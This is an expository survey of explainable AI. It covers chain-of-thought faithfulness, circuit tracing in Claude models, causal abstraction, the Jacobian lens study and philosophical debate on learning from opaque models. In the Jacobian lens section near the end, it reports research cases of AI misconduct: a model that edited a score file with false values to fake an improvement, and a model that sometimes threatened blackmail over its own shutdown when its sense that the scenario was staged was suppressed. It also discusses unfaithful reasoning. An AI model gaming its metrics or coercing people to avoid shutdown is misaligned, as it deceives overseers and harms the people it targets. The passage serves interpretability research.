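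Another proposal is to let people ask questions, as they would of a human adviser. The survey reports mixed results for interactive explanations. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard that offered the same kinds of explanation. The 306 participants judged loan applications, first alone and then with AI advice. The chat assistant improved understanding and trust only a little, and both groups relied on the AI too much. Using a language model to make the conversation more natural increased this over-reliance. The researchers inferred from these results that the illusion of explanatory depth was to blame, but they did not test this directly.

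Asking people to make their own estimate before they see the AI's may help more than changing the explanation. People who did this were better at correcting the price of the overpriced apartment. But *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, warns that people can become attached to their first answer and pay less attention to the AI. A warning about unusual cases avoids this problem, but someone has to know which cases are unusual, or build a second model to detect them.

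Chromik and colleagues suggest building a test into the system so that users find out what they have misunderstood. In their study, 85 per cent of the moderated group and 69 per cent of the online group said the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. These are also self-ratings, but these participants had at least seen their scores. A bank could do the same by asking new loan officers to predict a few of its model's decisions, including the one about Ana, before they start explaining decisions to applicants.

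## Can language models be explained truthfully?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A user can ask it why it gave an answer, and it will write an explanation. Researchers can also trace how the parts of the network produced the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did both with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and got two different accounts.

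They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Inside the network, they found two calculations running in parallel:

- A rough one estimates the size of the sum. Some parts of the network respond to numbers of about the right size, and together they signal that the sum is near 92.
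- An exact one finds only the last digit. A part that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 signals that the sum ends in 5.

The network then combines the two results. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so 95 is the only one within 5 of 92. The rough estimate can be off by 4 and still lead to the right answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model reached its answer both in the conversation and when given only the sum, and found that it used the same parts in both cases. They think the accounts differ because the model learned to add and learned to explain in separate ways. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights until they produced right answers, and it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. The model's account is false only as a description of what the network did, and it is still a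 good justification because anyone can follow it and confirm that the sum is 95.

Asking for more sums would not expose the mistake, because both methods give correct answers and someone who believed the model's account would predict them perfectly. To tell the methods apart, researchers have to change something inside the network. Suppose they replaced the signal for "6 and 9" with the signal for "1 and 2" and left everything else alone. If the network carried, the ones would make 3 with nothing to carry, the tens would make 8, and the answer would be 83. If it combined a rough estimate with a last digit, the answer would be the number near 92 that ends in 3, which is 93.

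Lindsey and colleagues made a similar replacement in journal citations, where the same part of the network helps the model predict the year from the volume number. For example, volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 came out in 1995. When they replaced "6 and 9" with "9 and 9", the year changed to 1998. This confirms that the part sets the last digit, but a model that carries would also give 1998, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. Their evidence against carrying is the map of connections they traced, so it depends on how reliable their tracing method is.

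### Do models mention what influenced them?

The model in the addition case wrote its explanation after it had answered. Many newer models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. This text can contribute to the answer, because the model uses what it has already written as it continues. But the network may also reach the answer in some other way and write reasoning that merely fits it.

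Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful without examining the model's internals. They ask the same question with and without a cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C only when the remark is included, the remark influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes their result as showing that language models used their chains of thought to rationalize answers that came from superficial cues in the question.

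In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They found that these chains of thought were not always faithful. Reasoning models may still be an improvement. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that a comparison of three of them found them substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although the comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of cue, an appeal to the user's opinion.

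A planted cue can prove that an explanation left something out, but not that it is complete, because a model that mentions the cue may still omit a cause that nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for such omissions by checking whether models answer ordinary questions consistently. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving plausible reasons each time. Those reasons can't have determined both answers. Reasoning models did better on these tests too, but were not entirely faithful.

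Another approach is to edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or rewording it. The models could often still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the answer did not depend on every step they wrote. But this test has the same weakness as removing one feature at a time from Ben's loan application, because a model may use a written step even if it could reach the same answer without it.

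### Informative explanations that leave out a cause

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that planted cues are becoming less useful, because newer models change their answers less often in response to them. They measure what an explanation reveals instead of what it hides. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and explains its answer.
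2. The researchers take a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features.
3. A second model predicts how the first will answer the similar case, once after seeing only its original answer and once after seeing the explanation too.
4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

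(success rate with explanations − success rate without) / (1 − success rate without).

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, with scores between 11 and 37 per cent. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, since some models don't always answer the same question the same way. For one model that scored 35.6 per cent, someone who knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8 per cent.

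An explanation might help with prediction just by making a sensible case for the answer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced explanations with ones from models that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, or product line.

| Models explained | Score with their own explanations | Score with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
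| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged access to how they decide. But the advantage is small, because explanations from a model that had no access to the first one's workings gave between 88 and 95 per cent of the same benefit, depending on the model family. Perhaps the models decide in similar ways, so that one can often predict another correctly, but this also means that most of the score is not evidence of self-knowledge.

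For each model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Misleading explanations were not generally concentrated on sensitive subjects. In predictions of people's income, changes in education and occupation produced more of them than changes in race or sex, so the models probably had trouble describing how they weighed important factors, rather than mainly hiding bias.

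These results are consistent with the findings about planted cues. Suppose a bank uses a language model that approves everyone with a clean record, as well as anyone whose file contains a note that the branch manager likes them. Its explanations mention only the record. Among 100 new applicants, five have a past default and a favourable note. A reader who believes the explanations will predict the other 95 decisions correctly. If she would have got 70 right without them, the explanations cut her errors from 30 to 5, a score of 83 per cent. But a researcher who plants the note in the files of applicants with defaults will find that it changes every decision and that no explanation mentions it.

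Mayne and colleagues drew their cases from ordinary datasets, so their test measures how well explanations cover the usual causes. Someone checking for favouritism at the bank needs to know about the note, and she can learn little about it from an average over usual cases. The carrying account of 36 + 59 would get a perfect score on any such test because it predicts every answer, even though it describes the wrong process.

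### Tracing an answer through a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal parts to work out what algorithm it has learned. They cannot simply label each unit, because a typical unit in a language model responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, which approximately reproduces the original's internal activity using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or "a number ending in 9". (Elsewhere in XAI, a feature is an input, such as an applicant's income.) A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour.

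In a simple example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might do so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers first drew a graph of the features that contributed to the answer, which included both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

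A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervention, changing the activity inside the original network and observing the effect. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found by tracing a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the state to find the capital.

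The replacement model is a surrogate for the network's internal activity and does not fully match it, so each graph contains "error nodes" that represent the difference and that nobody can interpret. The model also takes as given the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture a small fraction of what the network does.

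Circuits tend to be incomplete. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Networks often have several routes to the same output, so a circuit that is sufficient to produce a behaviour may not be necessary for it.

### When does an algorithm explain a network?

Many researchers use causal abstraction to judge whether a network follows an algorithm, because matching outputs is too weak a standard. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match each step of the algorithm to a group of units in the network so that changing the units has the same effect as changing the step.

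The two-unit network version of the toy loan model shows how this works. Its first unit outputs 1 for a clean record or a guarantor, and its second adds 1 for a high income and approves the loan if the total is 2. Two algorithms give the same output as this network for every applicant:

- Algorithm A checks whether there is a clean record or a guarantor. It approves if there is and income is high.
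- Algorithm B checks whether there is a high income with a clean record, then whether there is a high income with a guarantor. It approves if either check succeeds.

Someone might claim that the network follows B, and that the first unit carries out B's check for a high income with a guarantor. To test this, researchers can run the network on Cara, who has a low income, a past default and a guarantor. The first unit outputs 1. They then run the network on Ana, who has a high income, a past default and no guarantor, but replace the first unit's output with the 1 from Cara's run. The total becomes 2, and the network approves Ana.

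The next step is to make the same swap in the algorithms. Cara passes A's check for a clean record or a guarantor, and if Ana is given that result, A approves her, as the network did. Cara fails B's check for a high income with a guarantor, so if Ana is given that result, B still refuses her. B gives the right output for everyone before the swap but the wrong output after it, so this way of matching B to the network fails.

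Such a swap is called an interchange intervention. It can settle questions that running the model on new inputs cannot, such as whether a network carries digits when it adds. Under the strict definition, an algorithm either is or is not a causal abstraction of a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no answer is too coarse, since some interpretations capture a network's behaviour better than others or explain only part of it. In practice, researchers often try a random sample of swaps and report how often the algorithm and the network agree.

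### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation can get a perfect score on this test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could search nearly every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two cases where only one input is 1.

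Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies researchers normally use to explain a network. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly on their own, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, or more than 45,000 in all. The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then search for it in the network. They proposed two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

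Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by an extra unit or connection, so there are fewer substantially different explanations than the total suggests. It is more troubling that two different algorithms passed the same causal test. Ben's three sets of attribution scores could all be correct because they were answers to different questions, but these algorithms are competing answers to the same question, reached by the same method.

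When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several rules at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but adding rules beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are tiny networks with simple tasks, and nobody can run such a search on a language model. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear in large models should show why it would.

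Researchers have also encountered contradictory explanations outside these searches. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task. The teams' explanations both appeared valid but contradicted each other.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. Testing whether a network uses an algorithm requires a map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's steps. If the map can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm, because the map can calculate the steps itself. The activity inside a network usually contains enough information to identify the input, so a complicated map can calculate a step such as "high income with a guarantor" from that activity, even if the network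 never calculates it.

Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only linear maps, which take weighted sums of the units' outputs. That is reasonable if networks store information linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction does not include that assumption. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be without some assumption about how networks store information. A claim about a network's algorithm therefore depends on a claim about how the network stores information, which needs its own evidence.

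Other constraints would reduce the number of explanations further. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving a part out. Some researchers already require a circuit to be complete, meaning that disabling the same parts in the circuit and in the whole network has similar effects, and minimal, meaning that it contains nothing unnecessary. These requirements often conflict, because adding a backup route makes a circuit more complete but less minimal. In the experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

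### What makes one explanation better than another?

Scientists in other fields also have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow their criteria. They consider an explanation in mechanistic interpretability valid only if it is about the network itself, refers to things that exist in it, traces a chain of causes and makes predictions that could turn out false. Among valid explanations, they recommend preferring those with more "explanatory virtues", properties that make a theory more likely to be true.

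| Virtue | What it requires | In the addition case |
|---|---|---|
| Fruitfulness | Correct predictions about new observations | Swapping the "6 and 9" feature also changed the year in a citation |
| Unification | The same parts explain different behaviours | That feature helps with sums, citations and tables of measurements |
| Simplicity | Few parts, or a short description | The account should not need a new feature for every sum |
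| Being hard to vary | No easy way to adjust it to fit anything | A wrong last digit would count against it |
| Lawfulness | An appeal to general principles | No known law says which method of adding a network will learn |

They define being hard to vary with a formula. An explanation *E* has this virtue if no small change to it would raise

log(probability of the observed data given *E*) − complexity of *E*.

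If complexity is measured in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, an exception that takes 10 bits to describe is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. This formula penalizes every addition, as does the one that CORELS uses to choose rule lists.

The virtues are most useful for choosing between explanations that have already passed causal tests. Carrying is simple and familiar and works for numbers of any length, so people who judged by those properties alone would prefer it to the account that Lindsey and colleagues found. Simplicity is also ambiguous, because it can mean the number of parts, the length of the description or the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the choice between such measures an open question.

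Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four interpretability methods and find that circuit explanations do well at identifying causes and making testable predictions but poorly at unification and finding general laws. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time and do not ask how it relates to others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing a model's features without any theory to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved.

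They find compact proofs the most promising approach. A compact proof uses an explanation of a model to prove something about how well the model performs, and a good explanation makes the proof shorter. Suppose the bank wants to prove that its two-unit network never approves an applicant with a low income. It could check all four combinations of the other inputs, or it could use the explanation that the first unit contributes at most 1, so the total can't reach 2 without a high income. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, the first method would need more than 500 million checks, while the second would still take one line if the network had the same structure. A false explanation would not support the proof. Nobody yet knows how to write useful proofs like this for much larger models.

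### Useful results without full understanding

Some researchers no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability research by how well it does on practical tasks. They would choose tasks where success brings progress towards some ultimate goal. For example, researchers who want to catch models that cheat might test whether a method can find a cheating habit that colleagues have planted in a model.

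On this view, it may not matter that several explanations fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and engineers can use either. They also mention a dispute over a method that finds algorithms by intervention. Critics objected that its interventions could activate dormant pathways, which the network does not normally use, and so misrepresent how the network works. Defenders replied that the method still let people predict and control what the network did.

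That reply is enough for someone who only wants control, but not for someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer last week, because a dormant pathway played no part in that answer. Explanations also have to predict cases that haven't been tested. The two formulations of mechanics agree everywhere, but two explanations of a network may agree on every tested prompt and disagree about the next one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists generalising from tested prompts to untested ones among the common gaps between evidence and claims, along with inferring that a circuit is necessary because it is sufficient.

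### What can a model report about itself?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) looks for the internal activity behind a model's reports. For each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues find the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. They average across 1,000 passages so that the pattern reflects a general tendency rather than the context of one sentence. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical object it uses, and they refer to combinations of a few of these patterns as the J-space.

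In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model named rugby. To measure how much the J-space matters, they then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the part outside did so in 5 per cent.

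The J-space is also involved in some unspoken reasoning. To complete "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, and the "spider" pattern appears inside it although it never writes the word. Replacing that pattern with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

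Much of what the model does does not depend on these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The "Spanish" pattern was active during both tasks but affected only the first, so seeing a word through the lens does not show that it influenced what the model did.

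A related experiment shows that a model's answer can be correct without revealing what guided the model. When the model continues a text and breaks each line at about the right width, no patterns for numbers appear in the J-space, and altering such patterns does not move the line break. When someone asks how long the line is, the patterns appear and altering them changes the answer, so the model reports the length from a representation that played no part in where it broke the line.

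This suggests why self-explanations are reliable about some things and not others. When another Claude model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space showed 21, then 42, then 49, so a report of those intermediate results could be faithful. It did not show how the network had added 4 and 17. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, connect this to the model that claimed to carry the 1. People, too, can mostly introspect only on slow, step-by-step thinking, and they often invent accounts of the rest. Dehaene and Naccache add that the parallel is not yet well documented. The addition study used an older model, and confirming the connection would require showing that the two addition pathways lie outside the J-space.

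Anthropic also uses the lens to look for motives that a model does not mention. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a model that was supposed to improve a system's score but edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as the model typed the false values. This suggests a motive, but a pattern can be active without having an effect, as the "Spanish" pattern sometimes was. In another example, the researchers tested for an effect. A model read about its own planned shutdown in a staged scenario and did not blackmail the executive responsible. The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read, and when the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. This supports the explanation that the model had behaved well partly because it represented the situation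 as staged.

Explanations of this kind are limited because the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in about the first third of the network. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, so other researchers can check those results without Anthropic's help.

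## Can an opaque model help us understand the world?

Scientists who use opaque models to study proteins or diseases usually care more about the subject than the model, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model can mislead them about the subject. For example, a network might predict lung cancer from photographs of people's hands. Smoking stains the fingers and also causes cancer, so the network could do this quite well by detecting stains. A faithful explanation would be "high risk because of stained fingers", but the stains don't cause cancer.

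### How segregation could happen, and how it did

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world with a model is link uncertainty, not the model's complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models.

Her first example is a model simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. Thomas Schelling designed it to study why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though every coin would have stayed where only 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind.

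Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation of segregation. It shows that segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. A how-actually explanation identifies what did produce segregation in real cities, and it requires evidence that people really move because of these preferences. Nobody had that evidence when Schelling introduced the model, but tests many years later provided a limited amount. The model could then explain more, even though the model itself had not changed.

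It also makes no difference whether someone runs the model on a computer or a checkerboard, or whether anyone can predict which coin will move next. Sullivan calls such hidden details an implementation black box. She accepts that someone who knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out would learn very little. But she thinks deep networks are less opaque than that, because developers know how they trained and tested them, and heat maps roughly show what the networks rely on.

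### Three equally opaque networks

To separate opacity from link uncertainty, Sullivan compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

Sullivan discusses a neural network that distinguishes melanoma from healthy moles in photographs. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, and they use appearance to decide which moles to biopsy. Link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it models, is therefore low, and Sullivan thinks the network can help doctors and patients understand why a particular mole needs attention. This applies mainly to white skin, because most of the training photographs showed white skin.

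Deep Patient is a neural network that predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on the records of over 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 conditions on 76,214 of them. The conditions included schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Deep Patient was more accurate than competing models, but surprisingly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of having the disease. If so, the network's predictions partly reflected doctors' decisions to order tests. Deep Patient shows that many diseases can be predicted from records, and it gives researchers patterns to investigate, but it doesn't explain why anyone falls ill.

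In the third case, Wang and Kosinski trained a network to identify sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified the gay person 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. They took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they noted that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan adds that other research provides evidence against the theory. She concludes that we learn nothing from the network about the origins of sexual orientation, however well it predicts.

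Comparing the three networks gives good reason to think that link uncertainty matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three are opaque. Similarly, three cars with equally worn brakes may stop at different distances because their tyres differ, even though the brakes also affect stopping distance.

### Can anyone establish the link without looking inside?

The case of the faces suggests that opacity does matter. Grooming counts against the hormone theory only because the researchers found that the network was using it. Similarly, the evidence about moles links their appearance to cancer, but it doesn't link the features this network uses to cancer. If the network relied on the lighting in the photographs, that evidence would not support its predictions.

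Schelling chose the rule in his model of segregation himself, so anyone who wanted to test the model knew to ask whether people move when they are heavily outnumbered. But nobody can state the rule a deep network has learned, so it is much less clear what to look for in the world.

Sullivan also compares deep networks to a climate model that has to calculate factorials (5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Climate scientists don't need to know which of several methods the computer uses, because they know exactly what a factorial is. But nobody has a comparable definition of which pictures show a handwritten 7. Even if pictures are only 28 pixels square and each pixel is black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible pictures, and the standard collection of handwritten digits contains 70,000 labeled ones.

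The disagreement is smaller than it looks, though. In a later paper, Sullivan says that the higher-level features a model relies on are what matter, not its inner details. People can sometimes discover these features without learning how the model works. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, give an example from particle physics, where researchers train networks to pick out interesting events from background data. Giving a network extra quantities calculated from physical laws hardly improved its performance, but removing the same kind of information from the data ruined it. The networks had evidently derived the physical quantities from the data, although the experiments did not show how.

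How much transparency people need may also depend on what is at stake. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that greater inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim, calls for both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model.

Boge and Mosig doubt that even plentiful evidence is enough. AlphaFold2, which solved a fifty-year-old prediction problem, learned from about 170,000 known protein structures. Biologists can use it to understand the range of shapes that proteins take, but it does not provide a mechanism to explain why proteins fold that way.

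This is a counterexample to Sullivan's view only if evidence that a model's outputs are accurate is enough. There is excellent evidence that AlphaFold2's outputs match the shapes of real proteins. But Sullivan asks for evidence that the causes or dependencies a model uncovers are also at work in the phenomenon, and there is far less of that for protein folding. So she can agree that AlphaFold2 does not explain folding. However, to gather that evidence, researchers first have to find out which dependencies AlphaFold2 has learned, and its opacity makes that difficult. Boge and Mosig mention signs that it has learned part of the physics, and suggest that extracting this from the network could help people form hypotheses about how folding works.

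Philosophers also disagree about what kind of scientific model these networks are. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats them as highly idealized toy models, which can be useful despite being unlike the things they model. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats them as phenomenological models, which capture how something behaves without describing what causes the behavior. If either is right, a network may predict a phenomenon well while working quite differently from it.

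### When a reliable model and a faithful explanation are not enough

An explanation that is faithful to a reliable predictive model may still not describe the world correctly. Reliability concerns only whether the model's outputs are accurate, and faithfulness concerns only whether the explanation matches the model. Scientists can establish both without comparing how the model works with how the world works.

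Testing in new places closes part of this gap, as it did for the X-ray networks, but it can't expose a misleading sign that is present in every place tested. Suppose every smoker had stained fingers and nobody else did. A network that predicted cancer from the stains and one that predicted it from smoking records could then make the same predictions about everyone, so their test scores would be identical. Testing more people would help only if they included a smoker with clean fingers. Researchers could create such a case by scrubbing a smoker's hands, but they would first have to suspect the stains, and that suspicion would come from what they know about cancer.

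A faithful explanation of a model can still misdescribe the process it predicts, even if the model uses no misleading signs and its outputs are always right. Suppose a committee decides a bank's loans, and an economist trains a network to predict its decisions. The committee first approves everyone with a high income and a clean record, then approves everyone in the remaining files with a high income and a guarantor. The network is the two-unit version of the toy loan model, which checks whether an applicant has a clean record or a guarantor before it considers income. It predicts every decision correctly. But a faithful explanation of the network will include a step the committee never takes, which is combining the record and the guarantor into a single check.

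Even if the committee worked that way, the economist would have the same evidence, and an inference from the network to the committee would be right only by luck. To find out how the committee works, she has to study the committee, perhaps by reading its minutes. She could instead build a network that could only follow the committee's procedure. A faithful explanation of that network would also describe the committee, but only because she had already put that knowledge into the network.

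On a weak view, a reliable model and a faithful explanation suggest hypotheses about the world, which scientists then have to support with independent evidence. On a strong view, they show by themselves how the phenomenon is structured. The committee example refutes the strong view but not the weak one.

Opaque models can provide a little more than hypotheses. If the network agrees with the committee about every possible application, the economist can use it to work out that the committee would give Ana the loan if she had a guarantor. On the account that treats understanding as an ability, the economist then understands something about the committee's decisions without knowing its procedure. But a model must also be right about cases that people create by changing something. The network that looks for stained fingers could be as accurate as any model for people as they are, and still wrongly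 predict that scrubbing a smoker's hands would lower his risk.

### Turning an explanation into a test

Boge and Mosig hold that explanation methods can help scientists understand the world if researchers turn the results into testable hypotheses. They call a hypothesis testable if it is precise enough for some possible result to count against it.

They illustrate the value of this with scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured it, and the British navy later gave sailors a daily ration. But the remedy kept failing, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or used West Indian limes instead. These failures counted against the hypothesis that any citrus juice would work. The failures made sense once researchers identified vitamin C as the active ingredient, and manufacturers could then produce it cheaply.

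A useful test therefore needs a result that one hypothesis predicts and its rival does not. Boge and Mosig use a formula for how well a hypothesis *H* explains some new evidence *e*:

[*P*(*H* given *e*) − *P*(*H* given not-*e*)] / [*P*(*H* given *e*) + *P*(*H* given not-*e*)].

The score ranges from −1, if *H* would perfectly explain the absence of *e*, to 1, if *H* perfectly explains *e*. A score of 0 means *H* is irrelevant to *e*.

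Their main example is a study by Feldmann and colleagues of chemical compounds that might become drugs. Some compounds act on one target in the body and others on two, and chemists would like to know why. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to tell the two kinds apart, then used Shapley values to find which parts of each molecule mattered. In some compounds, the highlighted atoms formed the structure of caffeine. This suggested that a caffeine structure makes a compound act on both targets in a particular pair.

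Suppose the only rival hypothesis is that the pattern is an accident of the compounds in the dataset, and that the two hypotheses are equally likely. Re-examining the same compounds would leave the probability of the caffeine hypothesis at 0.5, because both hypotheses predict what is already there, so the formula gives 0. Now suppose chemists test a different group of compounds containing caffeine. There is a 90 per cent chance that these will also act on both targets if the caffeine hypothesis is true, and a 10 per cent chance if the rival is true. If they do, the probability of the caffeine hypothesis rises to 0.9, and if they don't, it falls to 0.1. The formula then gives (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

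Feldmann and colleagues found such a group by searching the literature. An earlier study had reported that a clearly different class of molecules built around caffeine acted on both targets. Boge and Mosig say the only reasonable explanation left was that caffeine played a causal role.

That goes too far. A few compounds in the original data contained the caffeine structure but were recorded as acting on only one target, and the models wrongly classified almost all of them as acting on two. These errors are good evidence that the models relied on the caffeine structure. But unless the records are incomplete, the same compounds count against the simplest version of the hypothesis about chemistry, because they show that a caffeine structure is not always enough to make a compound act on both targets. Boge and Mosig themselves suggest a stronger test, comparing a large and varied group of compounds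 that contain the caffeine structure with a varied group that don't.

They also describe two studies of cancer that fall short of their standard. In one, a network classified images of tissue, and a heat map suggested that it had located the tumours. The researchers checked this by staining the tissue, and the results were consistent with the map. The staining was a real test of a claim about the network, but it taught nobody anything new about tumours. In the other, a heat map showed that a network identified a particular type of tumour by its mucus-rich regions. The heat map made sense only because doctors already knew of a mechanism that links the two, and it produced no new prediction that could have turned out to be wrong.

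### Computational Interpretabilism

A position called Computational Interpretabilism gives post hoc methods a more central role in science. It rests on two principles. "Mediated understanding" means scientists learn about the world by combining a model's behaviour, an explanation method, their knowledge of the subject and empirical checks, without needing to follow the model's internal workings. "Bounded factivity" means an explanation may be approximate as long as scientists state its limits.

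Those who think an opaque model can help us understand the world point to a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreas tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin. But explanations of the networks' predictions showed that the best network relied more on two other types of cell and on nerve tissue. They also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances and found that the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

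This is a better example than the heat map of mucus, because the explanations led researchers to something unexpected. It also fits Boge and Mosig's recommendation, since the researchers turned a pattern in the explanations into a quantity they could measure. In practice the two positions differ mostly in emphasis.

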